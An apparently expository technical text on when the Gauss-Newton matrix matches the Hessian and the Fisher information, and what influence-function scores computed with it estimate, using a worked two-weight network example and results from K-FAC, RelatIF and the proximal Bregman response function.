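$R$ multiplies the slopes of the loss at the outputs by the second derivatives of the network, so it is small when either factor is small. *Stochastic and Noisy Oracles in Smooth Continuous Optimization* (Berahas, Cao and Scheinberg, 2026) gives a bound for least squares. If every output's matrix of second derivatives has norm at most $M$, the norm of the difference between $G$ and $H$ is at most $M$ times the sum of the absolute errors, or $M$ times their average when the loss is an average. In the two-weight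 network, $M$ is 1, the error is 0.5 and $R$ has norm 0.5, so the bound holds with equality. Unlike a finite-difference approximation of the Hessian, which has a step size that can be tuned to control the error, $G$ has an accuracy that depends on how well the model currently fits the data.

If the model fits the training data so closely that the loss has nearly zero slope at every output of every example, $R$ nearly vanishes however curved the network is. Convergence alone does not ensure this. At a minimum of the training loss, the examples' gradients sum to zero, but individual gradients can still be nonzero. For example, a regression on noisy labels converges with large errors on individual points. $R$ may still be small in that case, because positive and negative errors partly cancel in the average, but this is not guaranteed.

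With cross-entropy, unlike squared error, the output Hessian vanishes along with the slope of the loss as the fit improves. For a two-class classifier with a single output, where $p$ is the probability given to the correct class, the slope has size $1-p$ and the output Hessian is $p(1-p)$, so both shrink at the same rate as $p$ approaches 1. If the two-weight network is such a classifier and both weights are 2, the loss is 0.018 and $R$ is 13% as large as $G$, measured by their largest eigenvalues. With both weights at 3, the loss is about 150 times lower, but $R$ is still 6% as large as $G$. A nearly perfect fit therefore makes $R$ small relative to a fixed amount of damping, but reduces it much less relative to $G$.

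**Very wide networks.** In the neural tangent kernel regime, a network is so wide relative to the complexity of the data that its outputs stay close to a linear approximation around the initial weights throughout training. Hong and colleagues note that this makes $R$ negligible if the initialisation is suitable and the learning rate is small. A wider version of the two-weight network shows why. Its output is $\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\sum_{j=1}^{k} b_j a_j x$, with $k$ hidden units and weights of typical size 1. At $x = 1$, the squared length of the output's gradient is about 2 for any $k$, so $G$ does not shrink as $k$ grows. The second derivatives of the output have eigenvalues of $\pm 1/\sqrt{k}$, so for the same error, the eigenvalues of $R$ are 100 times smaller with 10,000 hidden units than with one.

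If a model's outputs are linear in its parameters, their second derivatives are zero and $G = H$. This holds for linear and logistic regression. It also holds for a deep network when the influence calculation covers only the weights of an ordinary linear last layer and holds all other weights fixed.

**Piecewise-linear networks.** ReLU returns its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. In a network of ordinary layers with ReLU activations, the outputs are piecewise linear in the weights of any one layer when the other layers are fixed. *Beyond Folklore* (2019) uses this to show that, away from the kinks, $G$ equals the Hessian within each layer's block, the part of the matrix that pairs a layer's weights with each other. Each such block of the Hessian is therefore positive semidefinite. *Practical Gauss-Newton Optimisation for Deep Learning* (2017) concludes from a similar calculation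 that the training loss of such networks has no strict local maxima where it is differentiable.

The blocks of $R$ between layers are generally nonzero, because the output contains products of weights from different layers. For ReLU networks, $G$ and $H$ therefore coincide only within each layer's block, although Martens's 2014 review states that the full matrices coincide wherever the Hessian exists. The formula behind that statement includes the curvature of the activation functions but omits the products of one layer's weights with activations that depend on earlier weights. Hong and colleagues give a two-layer ReLU network as a counterexample. The two-weight network is another, because inserting a ReLU after its first weight changes nothing while $w_1x$ is positive. Its $R$ has zeros on the diagonal and −0.5 elsewhere. Its Hessian has two positive diagonal entries but also a negative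 eigenvalue.

Many attribution methods keep only the diagonal block of the curvature matrix for each layer, so that inverting it takes less computation. For a plain ReLU network, such a method gives the same scores with $G$ as with $H$, because the two matrices differ only in entries that the method discards. This result does not apply to transformers, because attention and the smooth activation functions that most of them use are not piecewise linear.

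### Why a small loss is not enough

$G$ can be inaccurate even when the training loss is low. In a direction that leaves the predictions unchanged to first order, $G$ contributes nothing, so the only curvature in the damped matrix is the damping. For $G$ to be accurate in that direction, $R$ must be small compared with the damping, which may be thousands of times smaller than the large eigenvalues of $G$.

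The two-weight network shows this close to a perfect fit. Keep $w_1 = 1$ and the target at 0.7, and vary $w_2$ slightly:

| $w_2$ | Error | Loss | Smallest eigenvalue of $H$ | Smallest eigenvalue of $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | −0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.0093 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.71 | +0.01 | 0.00005 | −0.0094 | 0 |

The loss in the first and last rows is 2,500 times lower than in the early-stopped network, and $R$ is less than 1% of the largest eigenvalue of $G$. With damping of 0.001, however, the smallest eigenvalue of the damped $G$ is 0.001 in every row, while that of the damped Hessian is 0.0103 in the first row and −0.0084 in the last. Even at this low loss, the smallest eigenvalues of the two damped matrices can differ tenfold or in sign. An error of 0.01 gives a loss of only 0.00005, because the loss is half the square of the error, but $R$ is proportional to the error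 itself and so falls only with the square root of the loss.

How much this matters to an influence score depends on the query. At $w_2 = 0.69$ and damping of 0.001, using $H$, the predicted rates of change of the two weights as the example is downweighted are −0.0070 and −0.0052. Using $G$, they are −0.0047 and −0.0068. These different weight changes alter the model's output at $x = 1$ at almost the same rate, −0.0101 for $H$ and −0.0100 for $G$, because they differ mainly along the direction that leaves the training prediction unchanged. $R$ couples this direction to the one that changes the prediction, and $G$ lacks this coupling. No input can reveal the difference in this small model, since every prediction is a multiple of the same product of weights. In a larger network, the prediction on a test input may well depend on parameter changes that don't affect any training prediction, and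 its influence scores could then differ noticeably between $H$ and $G$.

Rhee and Byun (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Accuracy and Indefinite Hessians*, prove that low-loss parameters can include both points where $G$ is accurate and points where it is not. They study nonlinear least squares with a ridge penalty, $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - c\|^2$, which pulls the parameters towards a chosen centre $c$. Damping implies this penalty with $c$ at the trained parameters. In each direction, they divide the difference between the Hessian's curvature and the damped $G$'s curvature by the damped $G$'s curvature. The error of $G$ is the largest absolute value of this ratio over all directions. They then consider the set of all parameters whose penalised loss is below a threshold proportional to $\lambda$.

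Under their assumptions, the error is below $(1+\sqrt2)/8$, or about 30%, at every global minimum. The same low-cost set contains a point where the Hessian is indefinite (it has both positive and negative eigenvalues) and the error is at least 188%. Along some direction at that point, the predictions do not change to first order, the damped $G$ has curvature $\lambda$, and the Hessian has curvature at most $-\tfrac{7}{8}\lambda$. This holds for all sufficiently small changes to the labels and the centre, and for every positive ridge weight up to a fixed cap, so reducing the ridge weight does not remove the bad points.

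The theorem assumes that the model has more parameters than predictions, and that it is smooth near a reference point where the parameters can adjust every prediction independently. It also assumes that the set of parameters that fit the labels exactly is curved, and stays curved when the labels change slightly. The theorem proves that bad points exist but does not estimate how often training stops at one. It covers only squared error, so it does not settle the question for language models.

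Rhee and Byun's condition for accuracy is more useful in practice than their proof that bad points exist. At low-loss points where their bounds on the model's derivatives hold, $G$ is within 30% of the Hessian in every direction if the gradient of the penalised loss has norm at most $\lambda/(8B)$, where $\lambda$ is the damping and $B$ measures how sharply the set of parameters that give the current predictions bends. The bad point in the theorem fails this condition and is not a minimum. For a network that stopped training early, the size of the gradient relative to the damping is therefore better evidence of $G$'s accuracy than the loss is. Lowering the damping makes the condition harder to meet.

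### Weight decay

Weight decay adds a penalty $\tfrac{\mu}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ to the training loss, which adds $\mu I$ to the Hessian. The penalty depends on the parameters directly rather than through the network's outputs, so the Gauss-Newton approximation keeps this term unchanged and the substitute for the Hessian becomes $G + \mu I$. Damping changes the matrix in the same way, but weight decay also pulls the parameters towards zero during training and so changes where the minimum is.

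With weight decay, the gradients of the data loss and the penalty must cancel at a minimum, so the model cannot fit every example perfectly. In the two-weight network with target 0.7, the minimum with positive weights has $w_1 = w_2$ and an error of $-\mu$, for any $\mu$ below 0.7. Along the direction (1, −1), which leaves the prediction unchanged to first order, $R$ adds curvature of $\mu$ to the $\mu$ from the penalty. The Hessian therefore has curvature $2\mu$ in this direction, compared with $\mu$ for $G + \mu I$. The ratio stays at two even as weaker weight decay brings the fit closer to perfect.

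Rhee and Byun's guarantee for global minima does not cover this case, because it requires the penalty to be centred near parameters that fit the data, and weight decay is centred at zero. Training a network to convergence with weight decay therefore makes $R$ small compared with the large eigenvalues of $G$, but $R$ can still be as large as the penalty in directions that the data do not determine.

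## When is the Gauss-Newton matrix the Fisher information, and what does that make computable?

For squared error and softmax cross-entropy, the output Hessian does not depend on the label. The Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ therefore depends only on the training inputs and the model's predictions, and it equals the Fisher information, which measures how precisely data can determine a model's parameters. Influence methods can therefore also compute $G$ from gradients of the log-likelihood, using labels drawn from the model. Kronecker factorisations, which have extended influence functions to the largest models, rely on this equality.

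### The true Fisher

Suppose that the network's outputs $u$ define a probability distribution $p(y\mid u)$ over labels, and that the loss is the negative log-likelihood, $\phi(u,y) = -\log p(y\mid u)$. The true Fisher is

$$F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(\cdot\mid u_i)}\Big[\nabla_\theta \log p(y\mid u_i)\;\nabla_\theta \log p(y\mid u_i)^\top\Big].$$

Each training input's contribution to the Fisher matrix $F$ is an average over every label the model could predict, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities. The quantity averaged is the gradient of the label's log-probability multiplied by its own transpose. Using only the training label instead gives the empirical Fisher, which is generally a different matrix. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, warn that authors closer to statistics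 call $F$ itself the "empirical Fisher", because its inputs come from a dataset.

$F$ also measures how fast the predictions change as the parameters move. For a small parameter change $\delta$, the old and new predictions differ by about $\tfrac12\delta^\top F\delta$ in average Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.

### Why the two matrices are equal

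The proof takes three steps. By the chain rule, the gradient of the log-likelihood is $-J^\top g$, where $J$ is the output Jacobian and $g = \nabla_u\phi$ is the slope of the loss at the outputs. The Jacobian does not depend on the label, so it comes out of the expectation:

$$F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i J_i^\top\, \mathbb{E}_y\big[g_i\, g_i^\top\big]\, J_i.$$

This has the same form as $G$, with $\mathbb{E}_y[gg^\top]$ where $G$ has the output Hessian.

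Next, differentiate $-\log p$ twice with respect to the outputs:

$$\nabla_u^2\phi = g\,g^\top - \frac{\nabla_u^2\, p(y\mid u)}{p(y\mid u)}.$$

Averaging the last term over labels drawn from the model cancels the denominator and leaves $\nabla_u^2 \sum_y p(y\mid u)$. The probabilities always sum to 1, so this second derivative is zero. So $\mathbb{E}_y[gg^\top] = \mathbb{E}_y[\nabla_u^2\phi]$, and the middle matrix in $F$ is the output Hessian averaged over these labels.

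The third step removes the average. In an exponential family, the log-likelihood has the form

$$\log p(y\mid u) = u^\top T(y) - A(u) + \log h(y),$$

where $T(y)$ is a summary of the label, $h(y)$ is a weight that does not depend on $u$, and $A(u)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The vector $u$ in this formula is the natural parameter. The label enters only through a term that is linear in $u$ and a term that does not involve $u$, so the output Hessian is $\nabla^2A(u)$ for every label. Its average over the model's labels equals its value at the training label, and $F = G$.

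Kunstner and colleagues give this proof and note that it also works when the natural parameters are a linear function of the outputs. Tom Heskes showed the equality for squared error in 2000, and Martens extended it to exponential families in general. Statisticians already knew it from Fisher scoring, a version of Newton's method that replaces the Hessian with its expected value.

For softmax cross-entropy, one can check the equality directly. Let $p$ be the vector of predicted probabilities and $e_c$ the vector with a 1 in position $c$ and zeros elsewhere. If the label is $c$, the slope at the outputs is $p - e_c$, so

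$$\sum_c p_c\,(p-e_c)(p-e_c)^\top = p\,p^\top - p\,p^\top - p\,p^\top + \mathrm{diag}(p) = \mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top,$$

which is the output Hessian. For squared error, the corresponding distribution is a Gaussian with mean $u$ and variance 1 in every output. The slope is $u-y$, and its average outer product is the identity, again the output Hessian.

### A second condition for agreement with the Hessian

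The same argument shows when $G$ is close to the full Hessian. When labels are drawn from the model, the slope of the loss at the outputs averages to zero. The residual term $R$ is linear in those slopes, so it also averages to zero. $F$ is therefore the average Hessian of the training loss when every training label is replaced with a fresh draw from the model's predictions.

Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) use this in *RelatIF* to argue that influence scores computed with $F$ and with $H$ approximately agree when the model's predicted distribution matches the real distribution of labels. The loss does not have to be near zero. A language model cannot predict the next word with certainty, but if its probabilities are right, its errors tend to cancel in $R$.

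The cancellation requires many examples and probabilities that are right for each kind of input, not only on average. The early-stopped two-weight network has a single training example with an error of −0.5, so nothing cancels and $R$ is about half the size of $G$. A model that has partly memorised noisy labels also breaks the condition, because its predictions on the training inputs no longer match the distribution the labels came from. Barshan and colleagues observed informally that using either matrix returned similar training examples in practice.

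### Where the equality fails

A network that predicts a variance as well as a mean breaks the third step. Suppose that its outputs are the mean $\mu$ and the log-variance $\gamma$ of a Gaussian, and let $r = y-\mu$. The output Hessian is

$$\nabla_u^2\phi = e^{-\gamma}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & r \\ r & \tfrac12 r^2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The Hessian of the loss with respect to these outputs depends on the label, and its determinant is negative whenever $r$ is not zero. With $\gamma = 0$ and $r = 2$, its eigenvalues are about 3.56 and −0.56. The loss is therefore not convex in these outputs, and $G$ can have negative eigenvalues. The Fisher averages this Hessian over labels drawn from the model, which replaces $r$ by 0 and $r^2$ by $e^{\gamma}$. The result is a diagonal matrix with positive entries $e^{-\gamma}$ and $\tfrac12$, so the Fisher has no negative eigenvalues.

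Martens, who gives this example, suggests either using $F$ or converting the outputs to the natural parameters $\mu/\sigma^2$ and $-1/(2\sigma^2)$ inside the network. Both options give the same curvature matrix.

The equality also depends on where the network ends and the loss begins. Many programs treat the softmax as the network's last layer, so the outputs are probabilities and the loss is $-\log$ of the label's probability. The output Hessian then depends on the label, and $G$ becomes the empirical Fisher. If the softmax is part of the loss instead, as Schraudolph recommended, $G$ equals $F$ and the approximation linearizes less of the computation.

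For the absolute error $|y-u|$, $G$ and $F$ differ. The loss is linear on either side of its kink, so its output Hessian and $G$ are zero almost everywhere. But the loss is also, up to a constant, the negative log-likelihood of a Laplace distribution. Its slope is $+1$ or $-1$, so the squared slope is 1 and $F$ is the average of $J_i^\top J_i$. A loss with no probability model behind it has no Fisher matrix until someone chooses a model. Martens proposes a density proportional to $e^{-\phi}$.

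### Products with a vector

Schraudolph's method computes the product of $G$ with a vector $v$ as

$$Gv = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i J_i^\top\Big(\nabla_u^2\phi_i\,\big(J_i v\big)\Big),$$

working from the inside out. The forward-mode pass gives $J_i v$, the rate at which the outputs change as the parameters move along $v$. The backward pass then starts from the product with the output Hessian instead of from the slope of the loss.

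The multiplication in the middle takes little work even with a large vocabulary. For softmax, a vector $w$ of output changes becomes

$$\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-p\,p^\top\big)w = p\odot\big(w - (p^\top w)\mathbf{1}\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. One subtracts the probability-weighted average of $w$ from each entry and scales the result by $p$, without ever forming a matrix with one row per word in the vocabulary.

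In the early-stopped two-weight network, $J = (0.2, 1)$ and the output Hessian is 1. For $v = (1, 0)$, the forward pass gives 0.2, multiplying by the output Hessian leaves it unchanged, and the backward pass gives $(0.04, 0.2)$, which is the first column of $G$.

Forward-mode differentiation is awkward in some software. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) computes $J_iv$ using only backward passes. A backward pass on a vector $u$ gives $J_i^\top u$, which is linear in $u$, so differentiating $v^\top J_i^\top u$ with respect to $u$ gives $J_iv$.

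These products are exact for the chosen examples and need no sampled labels, but the solvers that use them are still slow. Grosse and colleagues note that LiSSA often needs thousands of products for an accurate answer.

### Solving for examples instead of parameters

$G$ has low rank when the outputs on the training set are few compared with the parameters, and the Fisher shows how to exploit this. For a classifier, build a matrix $A$ with one row for each training example $i$ and each class $c$:

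$$A_{(i,c)} = \sqrt{\tfrac{p_{ic}}{n}}\;\nabla_\theta \log p(c\mid u_i)^\top.$$

The true Fisher is then $F = A^\top A$. With $n$ examples and $K$ classes, $A$ has $nK$ rows, which matches the earlier limit of one curved direction per example and output. But the rank of $F$ is at most $n(K-1)$, because each example's probability-weighted gradients sum to zero. For the 1,617 images of digits that Hong and colleagues used, with ten classes, this bound is 14,553, however many parameters the network has.

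The Woodbury identity, a standard formula for inverting a matrix plus a low-rank correction, turns the damped inverse into a smaller problem:

$$(A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1}v = \frac{1}{\lambda}\Big[v - A^\top\big(AA^\top + \lambda I\big)^{-1}Av\Big].$$

The matrix $AA^\top$ has $nK$ rows and columns, whereas $G$ has $d$. Each of its entries is the dot product of two scaled gradients. In the two-weight network with squared error, $A$ is the single row $(0.2, 1)$ and $AA^\top$ is the number 1.04. The training gradient $v = (-0.1, -0.5)$ gives $Av = -0.52$, so the example's influence on its own loss is

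$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\Big[0.26 - \frac{0.52^2}{1.04+\lambda}\Big] = \frac{0.26}{1.04+\lambda},$$

the same score as before. The general Hessian offers no such shortcut, because $R$ does not come as a product of a few gradients.

The identity also shows the effect of estimating $G$ from a small sample of the training data. If a part $v$ of a gradient is perpendicular to every row of $A$, the inverse only divides it by the damping $\lambda$. For an example outside the sample, much of the gradient may be perpendicular to these rows, and that part contributes only gradient similarity divided by $\lambda$.

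Language models have too many outputs for the exact version. A batch of 1,000 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000 gives 50 million rows. Sampling one label per token reduces this to 1,000 rows but adds noise.

### Sampling one label per example

Computing the exact Fisher as a sum of gradient products requires one backward pass for every possible label of every example. The usual shortcut is to sample one label per example from the model's prediction and use only that label's gradient. Kunstner and colleagues point out that this estimate is unbiased and takes the same amount of computation as the empirical Fisher. Influence methods already need the gradients with training labels to compute the scores, so the sampled labels add a second backward pass.

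The estimate's relative error is largest where the model is most confident. Suppose a two-class classifier with one output gives one class a probability of 0.99. The exact output Hessian is $0.99\times0.01 = 0.0099$. In 99% of draws, the sampled label is the likely class and the squared slope is $0.01^2 = 0.0001$, 99 times too small. In the other 1%, it is $0.99^2 = 0.9801$, 99 times too large. If every example had this probability and the same output gradient, it would take about 9,700 draws to reduce the standard error of the estimated curvature to 10%.

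Some programs avoid the noise by always using the most likely label, but Kunstner and colleagues warn that this can severely bias the estimate. In the example above, the estimate would always be 99 times too small. With squared error, the most likely label is the prediction itself, so the slope is zero and so is the whole estimated matrix.

Drawing several labels per example reduces the noise, but each label requires another backward pass through the network, which takes most of the computation. Kunstner and colleagues therefore recommend the Gauss-Newton formula when accuracy matters, since it averages over the labels exactly and requires computing each Jacobian only once. With a large training set, sampling one label for each of many inputs is usually a better use of computation, because each additional input also reduces the error from using only part of the data.

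**Kronecker factorisation.** A Kronecker factorisation also needs sampled labels. A linear layer multiplies its input vector $a$ by a weight matrix, and the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to those weights is the outer product of $a$ and $s$, where $s$ is the gradient with respect to the layer's output. The layer's block of $F$ is therefore the average of $aa^\top\otimes ss^\top$, where the Kronecker product $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) replaces this with the product of two averages, $\mathbb{E}[aa^\top]\otimes\mathbb{E}[ss^\top]$, as if $a$ and $s$ were independent. The inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the inverses, so K-FAC only has to invert the two small factors. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full block has $10^{12}$ entries and the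 two factors together have 2 million. EK-FAC keeps the eigenvectors of this approximation but estimates the curvature along each of them separately, again from gradients with sampled labels.

### Whitened gradients and cosines

A positive definite matrix $C$ has a real inverse square root, $C^{-1/2}$, so the influence score can be split evenly between its two gradients:

$$\nabla f^\top C^{-1}\nabla\ell = \big(C^{-1/2}\nabla f\big)^\top\big(C^{-1/2}\nabla\ell\big).$$

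The score is then an ordinary dot product of transformed gradients. When $C$ is the Fisher $F$, the transformation is called whitening. Gradients with labels drawn from the model have mean zero and covariance $F$, so multiplying them by $F^{-1/2}$ gives them the same variance in every direction. This is exact only if $F$ is invertible and no damping is added.

Dividing the dot product of two examples' whitened gradients by the gradients' lengths gives the cosine of the angle between them, which can be used to compare the examples. The squared length of a training example's whitened gradient is its self-influence, the score it gets when it is also the query. An indefinite Hessian can make self-influence negative, as in the early-stopped two-weight network, and it is then not the square of any real length.

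RelatIF puts this to use. Barshan and colleagues noticed that the examples with the highest influence were often outliers or mislabelled, and that the same few turned up for many different queries. They therefore asked which example changes the query's loss most when its weight may change only so far that the expected squared change in loss, over labels drawn from the model, stays below a limit. Changing the weight by $\epsilon$ produces an expected squared change of

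$$\epsilon^2\,\nabla\ell^\top F^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log p\;\nabla\log p^\top\big]\,F^{-1}\nabla\ell = \epsilon^2\,\nabla\ell^\top F^{-1}\nabla\ell.$$

The expectation in the middle is $F$, which cancels one of the inverses and leaves $\epsilon^2$ times the self-influence. The best example is therefore the one with the largest score after dividing by the square root of its self-influence. For a fixed query, this ranks examples by the size of the cosine.

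Barshan and colleagues tested relative influence on a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. They looked up the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 test images:

| Ranking | Distinct training images returned | Mean predicted probability |
|---|---|---|
| Influence score | 4,869 | 0.511 |
| Relative influence | 26,430 | 0.928 |

The relative ranking returned images that were more typical and more specific to each query, but it does not estimate the effect of removing an image. Barshan and colleagues retrained a logistic regression without the top-ranked examples. Removing those picked by relative influence changed the parameters and the training losses about a tenth as much as removing those picked by ordinary influence.

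Sindlinger and colleagues also normalise their scores to cosines when they apply K-FAC to GPT-2-type language models, so that a few very large gradients do not dominate the ranking. The normalised scores are suitable for finding relevant text, but they no longer predict how much the loss would change.

### How the Fisher entered influence work

Barshan and colleagues credit the Fisher form of the influence score to Ting and Brochu's *Optimal Sub-sampling with Influence Functions* (2017), which used influence to decide which data points to keep when fitting a model to a sample. In *Interpreting Black Box Predictions using Fisher Kernels* (2018), Khanna, Kim and colleagues arrived at the same expression through the Fisher kernel, which Tommi Jaakkola and David Haussler introduced in the 1990s. The kernel measures the similarity of two data points as the product of their log-likelihood gradients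 with an inverse Fisher matrix in between. Khanna and colleagues used it to select sets of training examples that account for a set of predictions. Many users of the kernel replace the matrix with the identity, but Khanna and colleagues kept the matrix after finding that replacing it significantly affected their results.

In one experiment, they looked for the training images most responsible for a digit classifier confusing 4s and 9s. Removing the top 200 and retraining improved test accuracy, while removing random images generally lowered it. On a set of spam emails with 20% of the labels flipped, their method found more of the flipped labels than Koh and Liang's self-influence ranking. Neither result isolates the effect of using the Fisher matrix, because the method also chooses examples jointly to avoid redundant ones.

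Khanna and colleagues also claim that, for any negative log-likelihood, the Hessian at the optimum equals a product of first derivatives, which would make second derivatives unnecessary. The gradient is zero at the optimum, but their proof differentiates this equation as if it held for all parameters, which would make the Hessian zero. The valid connection between the Fisher kernel and influence functions is that $F$ equals $G$, which makes the Fisher kernel an influence score with $R$ left out.

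Teso, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations*, adopted the Fisher because influence scores computed with the Hessian gave unstable rankings. Their system flags a new example whose label looks wrong, finds the training example that most supports the suspicion, and asks a person to check both. The rankings were unstable because early stopping and noisy labels left the network far from a minimum, and further optimisation, preconditioning and weight decay did not help enough. With 20% of the labels corrupted, they measured how many of the five or ten top-ranked training examples were mislabelled. The full Fisher, which they could compute only for the simpler models, generally did best. The Fisher of the last layer alone came a close second, and both generally beat LiSSA. Replacing the last-layer Fisher with the identity led to clearly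 fewer cleaned labels.

This is good evidence that curvature helps and that a stable calculation matters, but weaker evidence about how $F$ compares with $H$. For the last layer of a softmax classifier, the Fisher and the Hessian are identical, so the last-layer method's advantage over LiSSA must come from something other than dropping $R$, such as using fewer parameters or avoiding an iterative solver. The experiment also counts mislabelled examples and does not compare scores with the effects of retraining.

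Grosse and colleagues combined most of these computational advantages in language models of up to 52 billion parameters, citing Teso and colleagues as a precedent for the damped Gauss-Newton matrix. At each position, they draw a token from the model's own prediction, compute the gradients for the drawn tokens, and use them with the layer inputs to fit EK-FAC. Because the model has a softmax output, the matrix they approximate is both $G$ and $F$. They include only the weights of the multilayer perceptron blocks and treat each layer separately. They compute the slow eigendecompositions once, after which each query needs only a few matrix multiplications per layer instead of thousands of solver steps.

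The same combination is now routine. In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) use a damped Gauss-Newton matrix with EK-FAC and compressed gradients to choose training data for an 8-billion-parameter language model. They give "to ensure invertibility" as their reason for using the matrix, which explains why the calculation works but not what the resulting score predicts.

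## What question does an estimate with the Gauss-Newton matrix answer?

An influence score computed with the damped Gauss-Newton matrix estimates how a model would respond to a small change in one example's weight if penalties kept its predictions and parameters near their current values. Bae and colleagues call this response the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). They proposed this interpretation after Basu, Pope and Feizi reported in 2020 that influence estimates for deep networks were fragile and often disagreed with retraining. For the PBRF, the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ is the exact curvature matrix, and the damping comes from the penalty on parameter changes.

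### The objective and its three terms

Let $\theta^s$ be the parameters at which training stopped, whether or not they are a minimum, and let $u_i^s$ be the network's outputs there on training input $i$. The PBRF is

$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n D_i\big(u_i(\theta),\,u_i^s\big) \;-\; \epsilon\,\ell(z_m,\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2.$$

The first term penalises changes to the predictions on the training inputs. The second reduces the weight of the example $z_m$ by $\epsilon$, as in the classical response function. The third penalises changes to the parameters.

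$D_i$ is the Bregman divergence of the loss, which measures how far the loss at the new outputs lies above its tangent at the old ones:

$$D_i(u,u^s) = \phi(u,y_i) - \phi(u^s,y_i) - \nabla_u\phi(u^s,y_i)^\top(u-u^s).$$

A convex function never falls below its tangent, so $D_i$ is never negative, and it is zero when the outputs have not changed. With $\epsilon = 0$, both penalties are therefore at their minimum at $\theta^s$, so $\theta^s$ minimises the objective no matter how early training stopped. The classical response function lacks this property because, if training stopped early, minimising the ordinary loss would move the parameters even with every example's weight unchanged.

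For half the squared error, the definition gives

$$D_i = \tfrac12\|u-y_i\|^2 - \tfrac12\|u^s-y_i\|^2 - (u^s-y_i)^\top(u-u^s) = \tfrac12\|u-u^s\|^2.$$

For softmax cross-entropy, write the loss as $A(u) - u_y$, where $A(u) = \log\sum_j e^{u_j}$. The gradient of $A$ is the vector of predicted probabilities, so

$$D_i = A(u) - A(u^s) - (p^s)^\top(u-u^s) = \sum_j p^s_j \log\frac{p^s_j}{p_j},$$

which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the old predictions to the new. The label has dropped out of both results, because it enters these losses only through terms that are constant or linear in the outputs, and subtracting the tangent cancels such terms. Bae and colleagues describe the first term as a training loss in which the model's own predictions replace the labels. Apart from $z_m$'s own label, the training labels matter only through their earlier effect on $\theta^s$.

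The construction requires a loss that is convex in the outputs. For a network that predicts both a mean and a variance, the divergence can be negative, and $\theta^s$ may then not minimise the objective.

### Why the residual term vanishes

The split of the Hessian into $G$ and $R$ applies to any function of the network's outputs, including the divergence. Differentiating $D_i$ with respect to its first argument gives

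$$\nabla_u D_i = \nabla_u\phi(u,y_i) - \nabla_u\phi(u^s,y_i), \qquad \nabla_u^2 D_i = \nabla_u^2\phi(u,y_i).$$

The divergence has the same output Hessian as the loss, but its slope is zero at the current outputs. The Hessian of the first term with respect to the parameters is therefore

$$\frac1n\sum_i J_i^\top\,(\nabla_u^2\phi_i)\,J_i \;+\; \frac1n\sum_i\sum_j \underbrace{(\nabla_u D_i)_j}_{=\,0\ \text{at}\ \theta^s}\nabla_\theta^2 u_{ij} \;=\; G.$$

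The network's second derivatives contribute nothing, however large they are, because each is multiplied by a slope of zero. Adding the second derivative of the proximity penalty gives $G + \lambda I$ as the Hessian of the whole objective at $\theta^s$ and $\epsilon = 0$.

The rest follows the classical derivation. The objective's gradient is zero along the path $\theta(\epsilon)$, and differentiating that condition at $\epsilon = 0$ gives

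$$(G+\lambda I)\,\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0} - \nabla\ell(z_m,\theta^s) = 0, \qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0} = (G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla\ell(z_m,\theta^s).$$

Multiplying by the query gradient gives the influence score, which is therefore the exact rate at which the query changes along the PBRF. Using the Hessian in place of $G$ would give the wrong rate unless $R$ were zero. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the argument and its conditions: the outputs and the loss must have continuous second derivatives near $\theta^s$, the loss must be convex in the outputs, and $\lambda$ must be positive. For ReLU networks, the result holds away from the kinks.

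Bae and colleagues derived the same formula by replacing the network in the divergence with its tangent at $\theta^s$, the loss in the divergence with a quadratic, and the loss of $z_m$ with its linear approximation. The resulting problem has the exact solution $\theta^s + \epsilon\,(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla\ell$ for every $\epsilon$. These approximations are not needed to obtain $G$. Grosse and colleagues obtained $G + \lambda I$ by differentiating the original objective, with the full nonlinear network in it. The two derivations agree because the replacements change only how the solution responds to larger $\epsilon$, leaving its first derivative at $\epsilon = 0$ unchanged.

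Heo, Yun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* that Teso and colleagues proposed the formula as an approximation to the classical score before Bae and colleagues supplied a response function to match it. Heo and colleagues adapted that response function to networks that make predictions about the nodes of a graph. To estimate the effect of deleting or inserting a link, they replaced the loss of $z_m$ with the difference between the training losses on the original and the edited graph. They kept both penalties, so the curvature matrix is still $G + \lambda I$. Editing a link also changes the network's outputs even when the parameters are fixed, so they added a separate term for that effect.

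### The response in the two-weight network

The early-stopped network $w_2w_1x$ outputs 0.2 at $x = 1$, where the target is 0.7. In the Hessian of the loss, the error of −0.5 multiplies the mixed second derivative of the output. Replacing the loss with $D = \tfrac12(w_1w_2 - 0.2)^2$ changes the target to the network's current output, so the error is zero and the Hessian at $w_1 = 1$, $w_2 = 0.2$ is $G$.

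Suppose we add weight $e$ to the example, which is the same as setting $\epsilon = -e$, and leave out the damping. The objective depends on the weights only through the output $u$:

$$\tfrac12(u-0.2)^2 + \tfrac{e}{2}(u-0.7)^2, \qquad\text{with its minimum at}\quad u = \frac{0.2+0.7e}{1+e}.$$

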